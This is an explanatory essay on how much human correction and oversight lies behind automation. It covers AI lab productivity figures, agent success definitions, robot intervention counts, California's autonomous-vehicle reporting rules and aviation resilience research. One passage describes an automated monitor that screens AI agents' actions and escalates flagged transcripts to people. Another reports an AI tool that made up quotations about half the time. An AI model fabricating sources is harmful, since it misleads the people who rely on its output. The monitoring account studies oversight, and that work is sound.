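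Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without any AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

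Reports of individual successes have the same gap. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer who oversaw it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic doesn't report how long the engineer spent overseeing the work. Even two months of oversight would leave a large saving, so the omission is no reason to doubt that Claude helped a lot, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much time it saved.

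In another project that month, Claude agents investigated how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. A rubric lets an agent check whether each attempt was an improvement, and many research questions don't have one. Writing the rubric was preparation, like picking up socks before a robot vacuum starts, though it takes much more skill.

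### When does an assisted task count as a success?

OpenAI has published a figure that does include human help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's word "involved" is weaker than "needed". A researcher may have interrupted an agent that was about to succeed, or changed her mind about what she wanted. But OpenAI also writes that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on complex tasks, so it evidently thinks many of the interventions mattered.

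OpenAI counts a task as successful even if someone intervened. Anthropic's success rate for Claude Code has a stricter definition, under which a session succeeds only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without requiring corrections. The choice of definition can matter more than the quality of the agent. Imagine 100 tasks with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Tasks | Success by OpenAI's definition | Success by Anthropic's definition |
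|---|---|---|---|
| Right with no intervention | 35 | yes | yes |
| Right after a correction | 45 | yes | no |
| Wrong | 20 | no | no |
| **Success rate** | | **80%** | **35%** |

People intervened in 45 of the 80 successes, or 56%, which fits OpenAI's "over half". The agent succeeded without help in the other 35, so its unaided success rate p is at least 35%. If no intervention caused a failure, p is at most 80%, which it would reach if the agent could have corrected its mistakes in all 45 by itself.

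On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate under the stricter definition was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is decent evidence that Claude needs fewer corrections than before, and Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. The figure omits what people did before and after the session. It also depends on a Claude model as judge. If the judge relies on what users say, a user who misses a mistake and accepts a wrong answer will make the agent look better.

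OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones that take people longest to check. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions lasted. The "four to eight hours" is an estimate of how long the task would take a person without the agent. On a task that would take six hours, a researcher who spends five minutes putting the agent back on course saves nearly all of that time, while one who spends three hours finding out what went wrong saves half.

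Another of OpenAI's figures compares the hours that agents ran with the hours that people worked. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the agent total, and the human total includes all the staff's work, whether or not it involved agents. So the ratio doesn't mean that one researcher can look after three agents, or that the agents did three people's work.

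Agents also replace help from colleagues that nobody was recording. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had problems. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel have also fallen, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. A critic who counts the time researchers spend correcting agents should also subtract the time colleagues no longer spend helping those researchers.

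People don't always steer well, either. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic selected both sets by how well the researcher had done, they can't show how often human steering helps overall. But they suggest that r and h (the share of good results that people spoil) are both above zero in this kind of work.

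### Who reviews the extra code?

If engineers merge eight times as many lines of code and people review every line, the reviewers have eight times as much to read. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had reviewed every change. People or other checks would still have needed to catch the rest.

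Managers can miss this extra reading if they judge the code by the share of proposed changes that a team accepts (the merge rate) and the share of accepted changes that it later undoes (the revert rate).

Suppose a team used to receive 100 proposed changes a month and spent 20 minutes reviewing each, or 33 hours in all. With AI, it receives 200 changes of the same size, and its merge and revert rates stay flat. Reviewing them as before would take 67 hours, and if the team can spare only the original 33, each change gets 10 minutes. The rates could stay flat because reviewers doubled their hours, because the code improved enough to need less checking, or because reviewers checked less and the problems haven't surfaced yet. A manager who sees only the rates can't tell which. If the team used to undo two changes a month, the same revert rate means it now undoes about four.

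OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort. Progress also depends on computing power, so the gap between output and progress can't be used to estimate how much human work the figures leave out.

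### A scale for who leads the work

Anthropic has tried to measure the human part more directly. In September 2026 it introduced an R&D Automation Index, one of several metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, listed more than 60 tasks involved in developing AI models and rated how far current AI automates each one:

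| Level | AI's role | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Works much as before, with an occasional lookup or polished paragraph |
| 2 | Assists | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Makes a high-level request, then supervises, corrects and approves |
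| 5 | Autonomous | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So over 64% was at level 3, where a person still directs the work closely.

This scale improves on the share of AI-written lines because each level describes what the human does. The headline that Claude "leads" 26% of the work is still easy to misread, since level 4 by definition includes human supervision and correction. Because the scale has discrete levels, a small change in human effort can also coincide with a large change in the index. Suppose people spend 40 minutes on each of 25 similar tasks just below level 4, and a better model cuts this to 35 minutes and moves the tasks just above the threshold.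 The number of tasks at level 4 rises by 25, while human effort on them falls by an eighth. Effort can also fall by half within a level without changing the index.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. If an engineer fixes Claude's output and posts only that the job is done, the record shows work-as-disclosed, and a rater will probably rate the task too high.

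The raters were Anthropic's own models. A model can apply the same rules to far more records than a team of people can, but it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it is rating. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, though it isn't obvious in which direction, because a high number impresses investors but alarms regulators. Epoch AI's ratings on the scale came from people, and Epoch AI calls them "quite subjective".

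Some of a model's classifications of work sessions can be checked. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared a model's classifications of the transcripts with data that the software records automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model classed as creating or modifying code, the data showed that code had changed. The software can't record whose idea a change was, so this check can't test the model's classifications of who led. Nor can it test the assessments in the Economic Index report, for which Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess how much autonomy users had given it in conversations from November 2025.

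One other number in the September release could be mistaken for an intervention rate. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before they carry it out, and that in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. But this monitor is automated, so the 0.002% doesn't include the times an engineer tells an agent that it has misunderstood the task. Humans become involved later, when a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

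Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor metrics like these, but so far such access has limits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers, much as Waymo worried about its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Earlier that year, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, described public evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

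### The script behind a university's chatbot

The work of supporting AI can be much harder to see in an ordinary office than at the AI companies, where most of the people who do it are engineers whose tools keep logs. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of a university project to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund.

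The fund's transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than Copilot could take in at once, and the project stalled. The insider then wrote a Python script that joined the raw records and summarised them in short report files, which Copilot could handle. Users would then see a chatbot that could answer questions about the fund, and a count of interventions would correctly be zero because the script had run before they asked anything.

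The programming was apparently the easier part. The insider also had to calm colleagues who feared for their jobs. The insider describes a manager who publicly questioned the insider's job title and a senior leader who demanded that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. Bureaucracy blocked progress for months, until a senior academic stepped in. Because the insider developed the workaround privately, it also became what Lee and colleagues call a shadow system, outside the university's oversight. If the insider left and the log's format changed, the chatbot might start giving wrong answers without anyone knowing why.

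The method is autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience, here from field notes, memory and old emails. One person's account can show that this sort of work happens, and can describe work that no outsider would have known to look for. It is weak evidence of how common such work is. It is even weaker evidence about the office politics, because the manager and the senior leader don't give their side, and their motives are described as the insider perceived them.

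In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) studied 1,250 interviews about using AI at work. An AI conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. They argue that when AI removes labour from the visible product, much of it comes back as "invisible upkeep", such as prompting, checking and repairing. One scientist checked every reference the AI supplied, because it made up quotations about half the time.

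But many of the interviewees were hiding the machine's work instead of their own. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project, so a manager who looked only at the finished project would have credited the developer with the AI's work. In 38% of the interviews, Van Nuenen and colleagues found signs that the finished product no longer showed how much labour had gone into it, and in 82% of those cases the worker was creating or allowing the confusion. A language model did most of this classification, though it agreed with two human coders on about 83% and 86% of their judgements of how clearly each theme appeared. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms and were describing their own conduct, so the percentages may not hold for other workers.

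## How should human interventions be counted?

Suppose a company's robots make 1,000 deliveries and ask for help during 120 of them, once each. In 70 of these cases, the robot solves the problem before anyone answers. In another 40, a person confirms what the robot had proposed, and in the last 10 the person changes it. The company can truthfully publish any of three intervention rates:

| What the company counts | Cases | Rate |
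|---|---|---|
| The robot asks for help | 120 | 12% |
| A person answers | 50 | 5% |
| A person's answer changes the plan | 10 | 1% |

Each rate has a different use. A manager who plans shifts needs the 12% if staff have to open every request, including those that turn out to be solved. If the robots always wait for an answer, the 5% matters because 50 deliveries would stall on a night with nobody on duty. Of the three, the 1% best reflects the quality of the robots' plans, although some of those 10 changes may have made things worse.

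The choice also affects the trend. If an update makes the robots wait a little before asking for help, they may never send the 70 requests for problems that resolved themselves. The first rate then falls from 12% to 5%. The company can announce that its robots ask for help less than half as often, even though its staff still give the same 50 answers.

All three rates leave out help that the robot didn't request. For example, if a dispatcher sees on camera that a robot is heading for wet cement and stops it, the intervention isn't counted.

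### What a usable record contains

A company that keeps a few facts about every exchange can calculate all three rates, and others that a buyer or regulator might want later. This is what one entry could look like for a robot that meets a blocked pavement:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the exchange | The robot | Separating requests from unrequested help |
| What the automation proposed | Wait for the pavement to clear | Telling confirmations from changes |
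| What the person changed | Cross to the other side | Judging how much the person contributed |
| Waiting time | 40 seconds | Spotting saturation |
| Working time | 25 seconds | Costing the help |
| Whether the robot followed the advice | Yes, after a cyclist had passed | Crediting the right party |
| Result | Delivered three minutes late, undamaged | Finding advice that did harm |

The software has to save its proposal before anyone can edit it, or the record will omit any corrections. A blank proposal field is also informative, because a robot that needs to be told what to do depends on people more than one that proposes crossing and needs only approval.

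Waiting and working time need separate fields because they call for different remedies. Long waits suggest too few staff, while long working times suggest hard problems or a poor screen. An average isn't enough for either, because it can hide a few very long times. If 95 requests wait 5 seconds and five wait 105 seconds, the average is only 10 seconds, which doesn't show that five robots blocked a pavement.

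The result is often known only later, for instance when a customer reports that the parcel went to a neighbour. Someone, preferably not the person who gave the advice, must be able to add the result the next day.

A company that already logs every interaction, as Waymo does, could do much of this at little cost. But even with a complete entry, a reader can't tell whether the robot's own plan would have failed.

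### What should the count be divided by?

Suppose the 1,000 deliveries took five robots 100 hours each, over 2,000 miles in total, with one person on duty throughout. The 50 answers can then appear in several ways:

| Denominator | Figure | Good for | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 answers per 100 deliveries | Buyers who pay by the delivery | The company redefines a task |
| Mile | 25 answers per 1,000 miles | Setting help beside crash rates | Routes get longer or easier |
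| Hour | 1 answer per 10 robot-hours | Planning shifts | Requests come in bursts |
| Person-hour | 5 robot-hours per hour on duty | Estimating labour costs | Staff have other duties |

The task is the easiest denominator to manipulate. If the company counts loading, travel and handover as three tasks instead of one, the intervention rate per task falls by two-thirds. Rates for software agents are especially easy to manipulate this way, because a task has no standard size. Miles are harder to redefine, but moving from the city centre to suburbs where each delivery is twice as far would halve the rate per mile, even if every delivery needed as much help as before.

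Rates per hour are the natural choice for staffing, because people work in hours and requests queue over time. But an average rate doesn't show the bursts of requests that overwhelm staff, such as when all five robots get stuck at once on an icy morning.

A count of person-hours depends on whether it includes only the time staff spend handling requests or all their time on duty. If staff spend 5 seconds on each request that resolves itself, 15 seconds on each confirmation and 3 minutes on each change, they work for about 46 minutes in total, two-thirds of it on the 10 changes. The company then gets about 650 robot-hours for each hour of working time, but only five for each hour on duty. The second figure reflects the staff time the company pays for today. The first suggests how far the company could expand with the same person on duty if requests never overlapped, but in practice they will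 overlap.

If a company publishes its intervention counts along with the number of deliveries, miles and hours, readers can calculate the rate they need, and no one has to argue over which rate to publish.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California ran the best-known public count of human takeovers. Companies that tested autonomous cars there sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report of their miles and disengagements. A disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Readers could easily rank the companies by miles per disengagement, though such a ranking could mislead.

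The ranking meant little, because each company judged for itself when safety had required a takeover. Suppose two companies with identical cars each drive 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 20 times. One company reports all 20, or one every 500 miles. The other replays the takeovers in simulation, concludes that 18 were not needed for safety, and reports two, or one every 5,000 miles, which makes its cars look ten times better.

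Companies also tested in different conditions. A company that practised difficult junctions downtown would have more disengagements than one that circled quiet suburbs, though its testing was arguably more useful. The measure also created a bad incentive, since a company could improve its figure by encouraging drivers to take over later.

The count mostly excluded remote help. An earlier version of the California DMV's testing rules, *Article 3.7*, considered a car to be in autonomous mode "with or without a natural person actively supervising" the technology, so someone in an office who gave a car guidance while the software kept driving hadn't deactivated anything. Once a company moved its cars from testing into commercial service, the reports no longer included their miles.

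California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives the agency's reasons for ending the disengagement reports. The industry, as a group, had opposed expanding them. It argued that the number of disengagements had no clear connection to safety, that it was losing its meaning as the cars gained experience, and that companies would end up reporting large numbers of routine deactivations. The DMV agreed and decided to focus on takeovers that follow a system failure.

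Companies had an obvious interest in dropping an unflattering number, but much of their criticism was right. A weaker argument, which the DMV also passes on, is that disengagements, system failures and immobilised vehicles all capture essentially the same scenario, in which the car reaches a safe stop. But when a test driver disengages the system by grabbing the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the car may not stop at all.

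### What California requires instead

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April. The details are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service. Besides crashes, companies report:

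| Subject | What they report | In testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person in the driver's seat takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a driver as backup |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly | Quarterly |
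| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph | Monthly | No regular report |
| Miles | Distance in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

The new rules fix part of the old problem. Companies must report every system failure, whatever their simulations predict. Hard braking has a numerical threshold that a computer can apply without human judgment. But a company still has to decide whether a test driver responded to a malfunction or merely disliked what the car was doing, and two companies can decide differently.

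Testers had 120 days before the new monthly reports became compulsory, and the quarterly reports start with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the new system has produced data only since the third quarter of 2026.

### Is routine remote assistance reported?

None of these four regular reports includes a count of how often a car asked a remote assistant for help, or how often the assistant changed the car's plan. If the 1,000 deliveries had been taxi rides, all 120 requests could have gone unreported, provided that each car eventually drove on by itself.

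Immobilisation reports do include remote assistance. For each stranded car, the company states how long it stood there, whether remote assistance had tried to move it, and how it left the lane. One of the options is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which counts a car as immobilised only if someone must retrieve it or drive it, because the same rules say that remote assistance does not include driving. One company might report a car that stood for 20 minutes until an assistant freed it, while another might decide that the car had never been immobilised. Their figures could then again be hard to compare.

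A company applying for a driverless permit must tell the DMV what triggers a request for help, how quickly remote assistants respond, how they are trained, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. This information mostly describes how the company expects remote assistance to work, so it is closer to work-as-imagined than to a record of what happened.

An earlier draft would have gone further by requiring each remote assistant to hold a permit. The California DMV dropped this because assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control, and because frequent staff changes would make permits a burden. It notes that it can still formally request information from companies about their remote operations. Under its deployment rules, though, such requests concern incidents, and a question that an assistant answers correctly isn't an incident.

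If the San Francisco power cut happened again, the new reports would leave out some of the delays. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove on wouldn't meet the definition of an immobilisation, but a car that staff had to fetch would. The company would also have to state whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, so there would be some record of the worst jams.

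The Austin school bus mistake is harder to count. If a remote assistant in California wrongly told a car that a bus wasn't loading, and nobody got hurt, the mistake would fit none of the four reports. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who saw the car pass the bus could issue a notice of noncompliance. The officer has to record the time, place, number plate and alleged violation, but has no way of knowing that a person in an office gave the answer, so the DMV would have to ask to find out.

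These are only the DMV's rules. According to the law firm Covington, the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements for robotaxi companies are unchanged.

### What the EU's logging duty would capture

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act covers what a system must be able to record rather than what a company must report. High-risk AI systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the maker's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

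The article doesn't list human corrections among these events. A recruiter's decision to overrule the software's score is arguably highly relevant to monitoring the software, and a careful maker would log it. Another maker could log only inputs, outputs and error messages and claim to have complied. The logs are even less likely to include working time and waiting time.

The one exception is systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could find out who checked a match, but not necessarily whether that person hesitated or how often checkers disagree with the software.

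The duty doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, which EU vehicle-approval law covers, and it isn't in force for other systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### When the count becomes a target

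People who are rewarded or punished for a number are likely to work on improving the number itself. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a large Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use rose sharply towards the end of the month. The researchers could read every query, and found that 31% either repeated one the employee had already sent that month or were unrelated to work.

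The company later halved the target. Its branches switched at different times, partly because some took headquarters' memo about the change as only a guideline. This staggered switch let the researchers compare employees under both targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop. Useful queries barely changed. Sales staff, the only group with individual results, sold 7% more.

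The original target had been of some use, since only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant before it and another 40% did so in the following two months. But the assistant's own screen displayed only totals, and a manager who saw only those would have concluded that the lower target had damaged adoption.

This was a quota for using AI, so staff had a reason to inflate the count. A company that wants its robots to appear autonomous has a reason to undercount human interventions. Its staff could help a robot by phone instead of through the logged channel, or record the time as maintenance. The study doesn't show how often people would do that.

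One remedy is to attach no bonus or penalty to the number of interventions, and to publish it beside waiting times and results. A company that cuts its count by ignoring requests would then have to show longer waits. Outsiders can also read a random sample of entries, as Gong and colleagues did with the queries. The company would still face pressure from investors and regulators, who will draw conclusions from the count whatever the company promises its staff. Reading a sample can expose padding, but it can't reveal interventions that nobody recorded.

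### Surveillance, secrecy and vigilance

A record that includes working times to the second also shows how fast each employee works. Suchman warns that visibility can subject workers to more control. Here, a supervisor could rank employees by seconds per answer and push the slowest to hurry, even though they may be the ones who look properly.

The company can reduce this danger by storing a role or a code instead of a name, keeping the key to the codes with someone outside line management, and opening it only after an accident. It could also agree with staff not to use individual times for pay or discipline. However, a code won't hide someone's identity in a team of three, where everyone knows who worked on Sunday night. Lawmakers also sometimes want the name in the log, as the EU's biometric rule shows. If staff don't believe the company will keep to the agreement, they will probably move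 awkward cases to channels that nobody logs, and the record will get worse as well as more intrusive.

Companies also object that the frequency of human help is a trade secret, which is one reason none of the seven that Senator Markey questioned would disclose it. The claim has some force, but a company can report the number to the regulator in confidence. California's rules already allow outside experts to review companies' safety documents, and Covington reports that the DMV intends to protect confidentiality through contracts with those experts. The public could get a delayed figure or a range.

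Both compromises lose information. A year-old rate may describe software that no longer exists, and a fivefold rise can go unnoticed within a published range of "1% to 5%". A confidential report won't reassure people who distrust the regulator, either.

The hardest objection to answer is that a falling count may be bad news, as it can be with nurses' overrides. Suppose staff change only 4 proposals per 1,000 deliveries next year instead of 10. The robots may have improved, or staff may have got used to pressing "confirm". The time staff spend on each confirmation gives a first hint. If it has dropped from 15 seconds to 3, someone should find out why, although a clearer screen could also explain it.

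A better test is to have a second person judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first answer. If staff confirmed 40 proposals and the second reviewer would have changed six of them, the count of changes is too low to trust. The company can also plant proposals it knows are wrong and count how many its staff catch, as long as the software blocks those plans from reaching a real robot.

A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both learned the job from the same manual. Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, and staff may learn to recognise them without getting any better at noticing the robots' real mistakes. With only 10 real changes in 1,000 deliveries, a company would also need many months of records, or many planted errors, to tell a decline in vigilance from chance.

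## How can human work that leaves no log entry be measured?

A pilot notices that the aircraft ahead is slower than expected and reduces speed early. The gap never becomes dangerous, no controller has to step in, and the flight looks like any other. If she had noticed two minutes later, she might have had to break off the landing, which would have left a record. Counting logged interventions can therefore miss the work of pilots who anticipate problems while including that of pilots who react late.

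The same thing happens with delivery robots. If a dispatcher knows that a school lets out at three and routes the robots around it, no robot asks for help and nobody changes a robot's plan. Even a very detailed intervention record would have no entry for the dispatcher's work.

Aviation has probably gone furthest in measuring such work, partly because its accidents are too rare to learn much from. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident in 10 million flights, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in accident statistics. They also objected to how companies were using those statistics. In 2016 Uber, which was planning air taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. That reasoning leaves out the accidents pilots prevented.

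### What pilots and controllers told NASA

For their 2019 NASA report, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport. They asked each pilot about a specific unexpected event during routine work, because a general description of the job might have been closer to work-as-imagined. They also interviewed 12 tower controllers for about 45 minutes each, gave them a questionnaire and held group discussions. The controllers had 33 years' experience on average.

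The researchers sorted the answers by four abilities that Hollnagel associates with resilience, meaning that a system keeps working through expected and unexpected changes by adjusting to them. They identified 17 strategies:

| Ability | Strategies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate (know what to expect) | 4 | Predicting that a published arrival route won't work today; preparing a second plan and deciding what would trigger it |
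| Monitor (know what to look for) | 3 | Listening to other crews on the radio; keeping track of one's own workload |
| Respond (know what to do) | 7 | Changing speed to help another aircraft; putting off a decision until more information arrives |
| Learn (know what has happened) | 3 | Applying rules of thumb from earlier flights; teaching a colleague |

Some of this work benefits only other people. Pilots described making the effort to report a bird strike over the shared radio frequency to warn the crews behind them. An airline that judged each crew by the outcome of its own flight would miss this work.

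Ten of the 12 controllers said they showed resilient performance at least once per session, one of several work periods in a shift. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no written procedure specified. These frequencies are weak evidence because the controllers were rating themselves and had just attended a presentation on resilience. The pilots' accounts of particular events are more useful, although they too depend on memory.

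All 12 controllers had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe what they did well. They agreed there should be a way to report successes. However, they thought colleagues might be reluctant to use it except for extraordinary feats, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud, because adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do".

The reporting forms made this worse. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's archive of voluntary reports, had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the primary problem, but only four for what a controller did about it. The controllers suggested 16 more, including "verified pilot intentions" and "anticipated potential problem".

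### Looking for anticipation in flight data

Airlines record detailed data on their flights but often analyse only the flights that exceeded a preset safety limit. Holbrook and colleagues searched such recordings for signs of two of the strategies.

They first looked for pilots who had corrected a problem before it counted as one. The problem was flying too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, one of the signs of an unstable approach. The search worked like this:

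1. The researchers took 500 flights that were too fast at that height and 500 that weren't.
2. They trained a neural network on 60 variables, such as airspeed and pitch, to estimate throughout the descent how likely the flight was to end up too fast.
3. Among the flights that stayed within the limit, they looked for any where this estimate had risen and then fallen.
4. They examined what had changed in the aircraft's settings or movement at that point.

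On one flight, the estimate dropped sharply after the selected speed was lowered. On another, it dropped when the pilot slowed the descent. A conventional analysis would have treated both flights as uneventful.

These two flights are examples, and the report gives no count of the others that fitted the pattern, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The recordings also can't show whether a pilot acted because she foresaw the problem or because she was following a controller's instruction or the usual routine.

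The other search concerned how pilots manage priorities. Before take-off, they must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range, but they can choose when. Across 980 departures from Barcelona airport, crews made 67.7% of these checks in five places, all at 90-degree turns. They made nearly half at a single junction, where they could probably see the queue for the runway.

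Holbrook and colleagues think pilots have strategic reasons for this pattern, such as fitting the check into a moment when they have less other work. Habit could produce the same pattern, for example if instructors teach pilots to do the check at that turn. The strategic explanation would be more convincing if the same crews moved the check when traffic was heavy. The researchers suggest interviewing pilots who use the airport.

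### Do pilots save 157,000 flights for every accident?

In *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* (Holbrook, 2021), the lead researcher compares how often pilots step in to protect a flight with how often their errors contribute to an accident, and puts the ratio at more than 157,000 to 1. The full arithmetic is in the slides of an earlier talk, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019):

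1. From 2007 to 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents, each of which destroyed the aircraft or killed at least one person.
2. Crews manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. That makes 48.8 million flights.
3. Human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of accidents. Using 80% gives 310 accidents.
4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000.

The 20% comes from a 2013 report by a government and industry working group, which drew on observations of crews at work. Holbrook applies it to flights worldwide, so the estimate assumes that the observed flights were typical.

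A more serious problem is that a malfunction the crew handled would not necessarily have caused an accident. The calculation compares malfunctions of any severity with errors that ended in disaster. To compare accidents prevented with accidents contributed to, you would need to know what share of the malfunctions would have become accidents if the crew had done nothing. Nobody has measured this, but it is easy to see how much it matters:

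| Share that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented per accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

The 157,000 figure is therefore better understood as a break-even point. Pilots prevent more accidents than human error contributes to if more than one in 157,000 of the malfunctions they handle would otherwise have ended in an accident. That seems likely, since aircraft would presumably crash more often than that if nobody responded to their faults. So Holbrook is probably right that pilots do more good than harm, but they could prevent twice as many accidents as human error contributes to, or 200 times as many.

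The estimate also omits what pilots do about storms, traffic and problems they prevent entirely, which would raise the number of accidents prevented. In the other direction, it omits the errors pilots make on flights that land safely. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) start from the premise that crews make errors every day and that how crews manage those errors matters most. Some of the malfunctions may have been harder to handle because of something the crew had done earlier.

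Holbrook called the calculation "a thought experiment" in 2019, but later accounts have tended to drop that caveat. *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) presents the ratio as something that "analysis of flight crew operational performance suggests". *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion article by the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, repeats the ratio but gives the number of flights as 266 million. A fifth of that would be 53 million, but the article says "nearly 49 million", which is about a fifth of 244 million, so 244 million is probably correct.

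The NASA team still called the ratio a "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA. The article also promotes the union's campaign against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. The ratio can't settle that dispute, because it doesn't show how many of the malfunctions needed a second pilot.

### What each method records

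Researchers and airlines have several ways to look for this work, and each has a different blind spot:

| Method | What it records | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line Operations Safety Assessment (LOSA) | How pilots handle threats and errors on routine flights | Expert observers and crews who trust them | Actions that stop a threat from arising |
| Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) | The same for air traffic controllers | Expert observers and controllers who trust them | Actions that stop a threat from arising |
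| Day-to-Day Safety Survey | Controllers' good habits in five areas | Expert observers | Anything outside the five areas |
| Cued think-aloud | What a crew was thinking, minute by minute | A simulator, video, a second day and analysts | What the crew forgets or reinterprets |
| Incident reports | How people got out of trouble, in their own words | A confidential reporting system | Days when nothing went wrong |
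| Flight data | The exact timing of actions | Recorders and data analysts | The reasons for the actions |

LOSA began when researchers from the University of Texas put observers in the cockpit on 480 Delta flights. According to Flight Safety Foundation, they wanted to know whether pilots were using the teamwork skills they had learned in training. The method depends heavily on trust. The essential characteristics listed in FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* include voluntary participation, confidential data, a promise not to punish anyone, and joint sponsorship by management and the union.

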